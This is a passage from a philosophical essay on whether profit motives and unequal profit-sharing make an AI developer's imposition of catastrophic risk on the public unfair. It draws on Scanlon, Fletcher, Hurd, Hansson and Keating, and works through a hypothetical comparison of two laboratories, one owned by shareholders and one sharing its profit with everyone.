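The British Psychological Society reports that more profitable companies tend to contribute more to society. If so, people are wrong about companies in general, but they could still be right about an industry whose worst losses fall on outsiders, because its profits do not reflect those losses. Someone who knows only that an organisation seeks profit might also reasonably expect it to spend less on protecting strangers.

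Neither set of experiments shows whether a profit motive makes taking a risk more blameworthy. Viscusi varied what the company had analysed, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues mostly asked how much harm a business does. A direct test would give people two cases that differ only in motive, with the same known risk and precautions.

### Three views of a developer's motives

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), separates whether an act is permissible from how much to blame the person who does it. He thinks permissibility usually depends on the reasons for and against the act, whereas blame depends on what the act reveals about the person's attitude to others. A doctor who gives a patient the right treatment only because she hopes to inherit his money acts permissibly, though the patient would have reason to think less of her.

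People who build AI because they think their rivals would be less careful may also hold large stakes in its success. On Scanlon's view, neither motive does much to settle whether they may release a dangerous model. An unjustified release is still wrong when the founder sincerely cares about safety, and her wish to be rich does not make a justified one wrong. Her motives matter more when we decide what to think of her and whether to trust her next time.

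A second view gives motive a larger role. It seems worse to endanger people for a purpose that has nothing to do with their interests. A surgeon who performs a risky operation normally does it for the patient, who may die but also stands to benefit, whereas someone who endangers strangers for profit is not taking the risk for their sake.

The surgeon is paid too, however, so the presence of money can't be what matters. A better test is what she would do if the money conflicted with the patient's interests. Even the Pinto case is less clear-cut given Ford's $2,000 target, because some of the savings on safety may have reached buyers like Gray as a lower price, although she didn't know about the danger. AI could likewise bring cures to people who own no shares. To show that it was taking the risk for those people, a developer would have to be willing to give up profit when their safety required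 it. The Anthropic founders' charitable pledge suggests that they care about more than personal wealth, but it doesn't show that they would cancel a profitable release.

On a third view, profit matters only as a warning that someone's judgment may be biased. The U.S. Supreme Court took this approach in the Exxon case when it refused to rely on a body of mock-jury studies, including work by Viscusi, because Exxon had partly paid for them. It did not have to decide that the researchers had done anything wrong.

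The hypothetical $1 trillion company's project benefits society if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.4 percent. Suppose a founder with $20 billion in shares honestly estimates that chance at 0.1 percent. If people with stakes that large typically underestimate danger fivefold, a better estimate is 0.5 percent, and the project should not go ahead. But if independent testers with no stake also arrived at 0.1 percent, her shares would no longer be a reason to doubt the figure.

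This third view is the most useful for deciding what a developer may do, because it gives outsiders something to check. It also applies to motives that sound better than profit. A founder who believes she is the most careful person in the industry has a motive to think her model is safer than her rivals', and selling her shares would not remove that bias.

### Grave risks without shareholders

Governments and nonprofits have endangered people without hoping to make money. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands that was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, where researchers were working with the virus. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet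 military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it began trying to build AGI.

If a drug company had leaked the same anthrax through the same carelessness, few people would blame it more than the Soviet laboratory. This suggests that blame depends mainly on how little someone cared about the people in danger. Profit is a common reason for not caring enough, but military advantage, scientific ambition and loyalty to a cause can have the same effect.

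Motive matters more to the choice of penalty. A court can deter a company that takes risks for money by making sure it loses money. The same penalty would do little to stop a government racing to build AI for military advantage, even if a court had the power to impose it.

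## Two imagined laboratories: is the unequal split unfair in itself?

Ford saved money by accepting a more dangerous car, so in the Pinto case it is hard to separate its motive from the way gains and losses were divided. An invented case can keep everyone's motives and precautions the same and change only who gets the profits. None of the scholars discussed below wrote about the invented case used here.

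### The shareholder laboratory and the shared laboratory

Imagine two worlds, each with 8 billion people and one AI laboratory. The laboratories are about to release the same model after the same tests. Their managers earn fixed salaries, own no shares and want to cure diseases. In each world there is a 1 percent chance that the model will cause a disaster that kills 800,000 people at random. Everyone, including the managers and owners, therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the disaster. At $10 million a life, that risk costs each person $10. Everyone also uses the model and can expect to get $4 more in value from it than they pay. Each laboratory's expected profit, after all costs, is $160 billion.

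One imagined laboratory pays its profit to 8 million shareholders, or one person in a thousand. The other divides its profit equally among everyone. Neither asked the public for permission, and neither will compensate anyone after a disaster.

| Expected result per person | Shareholder | Person without shares | Anyone in the shared world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Use of the model | +$4 | +$4 | +$4 |
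| Profit | +$20,000 | Nothing | +$20 |
| Total | +$19,994 | −$6 | +$14 |

The model is worth $112 billion to each world as a whole, so if a person without shares has a complaint that she would not have in the shared world, it must be about the split. Her loss of six dollars is small, but she would lose $600 if the danger and the benefits were a hundred times larger.

### Risks that run only one way

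George Fletcher, a law professor, gave an influential account of why some risks create a right to compensation and others do not. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher 1972) starts from the premise that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from harm. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so if two of them collide and neither was careless, neither owes the other anything. But a pilot endangers people on the ground who do nothing comparable to him. Fletcher calls this a nonreciprocal risk. He thinks anyone it injures has a right to compensation, although the pilot may have an excuse, such as that he could not have known about the danger.

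The person who creates the risk need not have acted wrongly. In a 1910 case from Minnesota, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolish, but it still made the shipping company pay $500 for the damage. Fletcher gives the people at risk compensation in place of the security they have lost, but not a right to stop the activity. He doesn't consider how useful the activity is.

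Both laboratories impose a nonreciprocal risk, because ordinary people do nothing that endangers the managers to a similar degree. Paying everyone a share of the profit doesn't change this. After a disaster, a bereaved family would have a claim for millions of dollars against either laboratory, and the family's $20 shares would not come close to settling it. So on Fletcher's terms, people in both worlds have the same complaint about unpaid damages.

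Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's premises imply people should pay for the risks they impose, whether or not anyone gets hurt. An airline gains nothing when its plane crashes, so if it profits unfairly at the expense of people on the ground, it does so while flying safely over them. Hurd offers this as a reason to reject Fletcher's theory, but her version of it does distinguish the two laboratories. The shared laboratory in effect pays each person $20 for a risk that costs her $10, while the shareholder laboratory pays her nothing.

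Hurd objects to charging for risk because nobody could add up all the dangers that neighbours pose to each other, and because there is no principled way to decide which dangers are of the same kind. For example, a wildcat that pounces from a height and a safe hanging over a pavement both threaten people from above, but it is unclear whether that makes them the same kind of danger. These problems matter less here, because most people pose no remotely comparable danger to the laboratory.

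Hurd's moral objection is harder to answer. Someone who walks under the safe without noticing it and isn't hit seems no worse off than if it had never been there. Hurd would say that a laboratory whose model does no harm has wronged nobody, although the people who released it may deserve blame. But her example depends on the passerby not knowing about the danger. The public knows about the dangers of AI, and some people already live in fear of them. People might also object to someone making money by gambling with their lives, even if the gamble succeeds.

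### An arrangement that works for each person

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson comes closest to answering the question directly. His *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) starts from a right not to have other people expose you to danger, and asks when it is acceptable to override that right. Most risk analysts would override it whenever the total benefits exceed the total risks. Hansson rejects this because it would let a factory endanger its neighbours' health as long as the rest of the country gained enough. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, almost all traffic would have to stop, since a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit the people it endangers.

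Hansson suggests looking at the whole pattern of risks. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes something you do use. A system that allows both factories can benefit you both, but it could also be very unequal. Hansson imagines a society in which one class is protected while another does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore accepts a risk only as part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of the person exposed and gives her a fair share of the benefits.

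Judged alone, the shareholder laboratory fails this test because 99.9 percent of people can expect to lose $6, while the shared laboratory passes. But Hansson judges whole systems, so a benefit elsewhere in the system could make up for the loss. A 30 percent tax on the profit, paid out equally to everyone in the world, would just offset the $6. A fair share of the benefits would have to be larger. Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal and does not specify how large the share should be.

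### Making those who gain pay for the harm

Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, is more concerned with who pays when something goes wrong. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997), he argues that people who benefit from a risky business should bear the cost of the accidents that are typical of it. He discusses a case in which a drunken sailor, returning to his Coast Guard ship in 1963, turned some wheels on its dry dock, flooding the dock and partly sinking the ship. The court made the government pay, even though it doubted that this would prevent such accidents, reasoning that a business can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of what it does.

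Keating's premise is that people are free and equal, and need both the freedom to act and security from injury. A serious injury can ruin someone's plans for her life, but a risk that comes to nothing usually doesn't. He therefore thinks sharing the costs of harm fairly matters more than sharing the risk. If a business can spread those costs over everyone who benefits from it, it may impose reasonable risks only if it pays for the resulting injuries. He notes that even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought it fairest for airports, airlines and passengers to bear the costs of aircraft noise.

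Both laboratories break Keating's rule, since the dead and their families would bear the full $8 trillion of harm. The mismatch is worse in the shareholder world, where nearly all the victims would have received none of the profit. But Keating counts buyers as well as owners among those who benefit. The shareholders can expect $160 billion from the model and its users $32 billion, so in proportion to their benefits, the users should pay a sixth of the cost of insuring against the disaster.

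This argument gives the victims a claim to compensation, but it less clearly gives everyone a claim to the profit left over. In a later essay, *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, Keating (2000) describes the aim more broadly, as a fair apportionment of the burdens and benefits of risky activities. That could also support sharing the profit, though he is still writing about accident law.

### Why the split might not matter

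Someone who cares only about the total will say that the two laboratories are equally good. She may still prefer the shared one, because $20 usually does more good for a poor person than for someone who is already getting $20,000. But she would prefer a bakery that shared its gains for the same reason, so her preference has nothing to do with danger.

We can use the bakeries to check our reactions to the laboratories. Most people think a bakery's owners may keep its profit, and that neighbours who never buy its bread have no claim to it. Someone who objects more strongly to the shareholder laboratory than to the bakery must be responding to the danger, while someone who objects equally to both is objecting to inequality in general.

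Hansson also argues against relying on totals. Minimising expected deaths makes sense for seat belts, because over thousands of accidents the number of deaths will be close to the expected number. A single global catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and there is no run of similar cases to even out the result. This is a good reason to be cautious about both laboratories, but not to prefer one of them.

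Shareholders can also reply that they risked money and other people did not. Suppose each of them invested $5,000, or $40 billion in total, while in the shared world everybody paid $5 in tax. If they would have accepted an expected profit of $5,000 each from a harmless venture with the same financial risk, they can reasonably claim that much here, which justifies $40 billion of the profit. To keep the other $120 billion, they must rely on the ordinary rule that owners keep whatever a business earns. That rule is less convincing when part of the profit comes from imposing risk on others without paying for it, and the laboratory imposes $80 billion of such risk, an amount equal to half its profit.

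The investors also chose their risk and can lose at most $5,000 each financially, while the public had no choice about risking their lives. Hansson remarks that it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune for myself. Still, the investors' money helped to build the model, and endangering the public did not. So it is easier to see why the laboratory should pay each person $10 for the danger than why it should give her part of the remaining profit.

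### Nobody asked the public

Sharing the profit doesn't make up for the lack of consent, just as a neighbour who takes your car without asking doesn't make up for it by leaving $20 on your doorstep. A person who would not accept the risk for $20, or for any amount, can object in both worlds to being exposed to it without consent.

But a rule that required everyone's consent would forbid much more than dangerous AI. Hansson points out that you could veto my driving in your town, and I could veto your coal fire, until hardly anyone could do anything. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts this solves the problem, because people who approach risk differently might not agree on anything.

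A vote would be more practical. If people voted purely in their own interest and believed the figures in the table, they would reject the shareholder laboratory by 999 to 1 and approve the shared one unanimously. The split therefore matters even to someone who cares only about consent, because it affects whether people have a reason to consent. In practice, voters would disagree about the danger. Anyone who put the chance of disaster above 2.4 percent would also vote against the shared laboratory, and the majority could overrule them.

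Consent doesn't guarantee a fair split, either. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) discusses a smaller danger, the use of personal information to train AI. People often accept terms of service without having a real choice, and the people whose privacy is at risk may not be the ones who benefit, for instance through better healthcare. The paper treats this as a problem of justice that goes beyond individual consent. Keating argues similarly that safety shouldn't be left to private bargains, because the outcome depends on how rich, well-informed and skilled at negotiating each person is. A desperate person might accept the laboratory's risk for 50 cents.

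Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, separates three roles: being exposed to a risk, benefiting from it and making the decision. Sharing the profit gives everyone a benefit, but the managers still decide alone. Conversely, the public could vote on the release while shareholders keep the profit. Voters could then demand a share of the profit in return for their approval.

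### Changing the case

Small changes to the case help show which part of the split people have reason to object to. The table compares a non-owner's expected result with what she would get if everyone shared the profit.

| Version | Owners keep the profit | Everyone shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | −$6 | +$14 |
| The laboratory pays for all the harm | +$4 | +$14 |
| One country's citizens are the owners | −$6 | +$14 |
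| The model is worth $30 to each user | +$20 | +$40 |
| Extinction, with the same risk to each person | −$6 | +$14 |

**Full compensation.** A fair premium for insuring against the $8 trillion disaster would be $80 billion. No private insurer could provide that much cover, but a government might. Shareholders would still expect $10,000 each. Fletcher's complaint disappears because victims' families are now compensated. Most of Keating's does too, although he would want users to pay part of the premium. Hansson could still object that people without shares get too little of the benefit, and the consent objection is unaffected.

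Compensation after a disaster never reaches the people who died in it. The laboratory could instead use the same $80 billion to pay everyone $10 in advance. That would include everyone who was going to die, but it would leave their families with almost nothing. Hurd's version of Fletcher's theory favours the advance payment, while Keating's emphasis on harm favours the insurance.

If a national laboratory is owned by the 400 million citizens of one country, each can expect $400 in profit. The other 95 percent of the world's population is exactly as badly off as in the original case and has all the same complaints. The problem therefore does not depend on private ownership, and a government that endangers the whole world for its own citizens' benefit is open to the same objection. A profit cap like OpenAI's old one would not solve the problem unless the charity that received the excess spent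 it on the people at risk.

The complaint weakens if other countries impose similar risks. If twenty countries of 400 million people each had such a laboratory, everyone could expect to gain $280, and the risks would be reciprocal in Fletcher's sense. If only ten had one, people in the other ten would expect to lose $60 each. Twenty laboratories would be fairer but also the most dangerous arrangement, so a fair split is no evidence that the total risk is acceptable.

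**Everyone gains.** If the model is worth $30 to each user instead of $4, people without shares come out $20 ahead. Bostrom makes a stronger claim of this kind when he compares AI development to risky surgery. Nobody expects a surgeon to share her fee with her patients, but she does need their consent before she operates.

Users might gain even more. If innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value they create, a profit of $20 per person would mean that the average user gains nearly $900. Sharing the profit would add only about 2 percent to her gain.

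Fletcher's and Keating's demands for compensation still hold after this change, because a bereaved family's loss is just as great however useful the model is to others. The complaint about profit becomes much weaker. Hansson could still say that the owners get more than a fair share, as the protected class does in his example. But in that example the workers do dangerous jobs while the protected class stays safe, whereas the laboratory's owners face the same danger as everyone else. The complaint remains strong only for people who fare much worse than the average, such as a villager without electricity who never uses the model and gets nothing in return for bearing the $10 risk.

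**Extinction.** Suppose the disaster is replaced by a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. Each person's risk of death is the same as before, so the dollar figures don't change, although they leave out the loss of all future generations. Nobody could be compensated afterwards. This is a serious problem for Fletcher, who lets dangerous activities continue because compensation can take the place of equal security. Without compensation, he would have to either accept that the right to equal security gives no protection against the greatest harm of all or let people stop the activity. The second answer seems better, because it would be strange for people to lose a right because violating it would leave no survivors. Keating's principle also has little to offer, since there would be no costs left to share.

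Hansson's criterion still works, because people can receive their benefits before anything goes wrong. Sharing the profit is a poor way to insure people against the $8 trillion disaster, since the laboratory's stock would probably collapse just when victims needed money. This problem doesn't arise with extinction, because people could only receive their shares before it happened. Equal shares of the profit could therefore give everyone alive today something in return for the risk, but would give nothing to the people who would otherwise have been born later, who also can't vote on the release.
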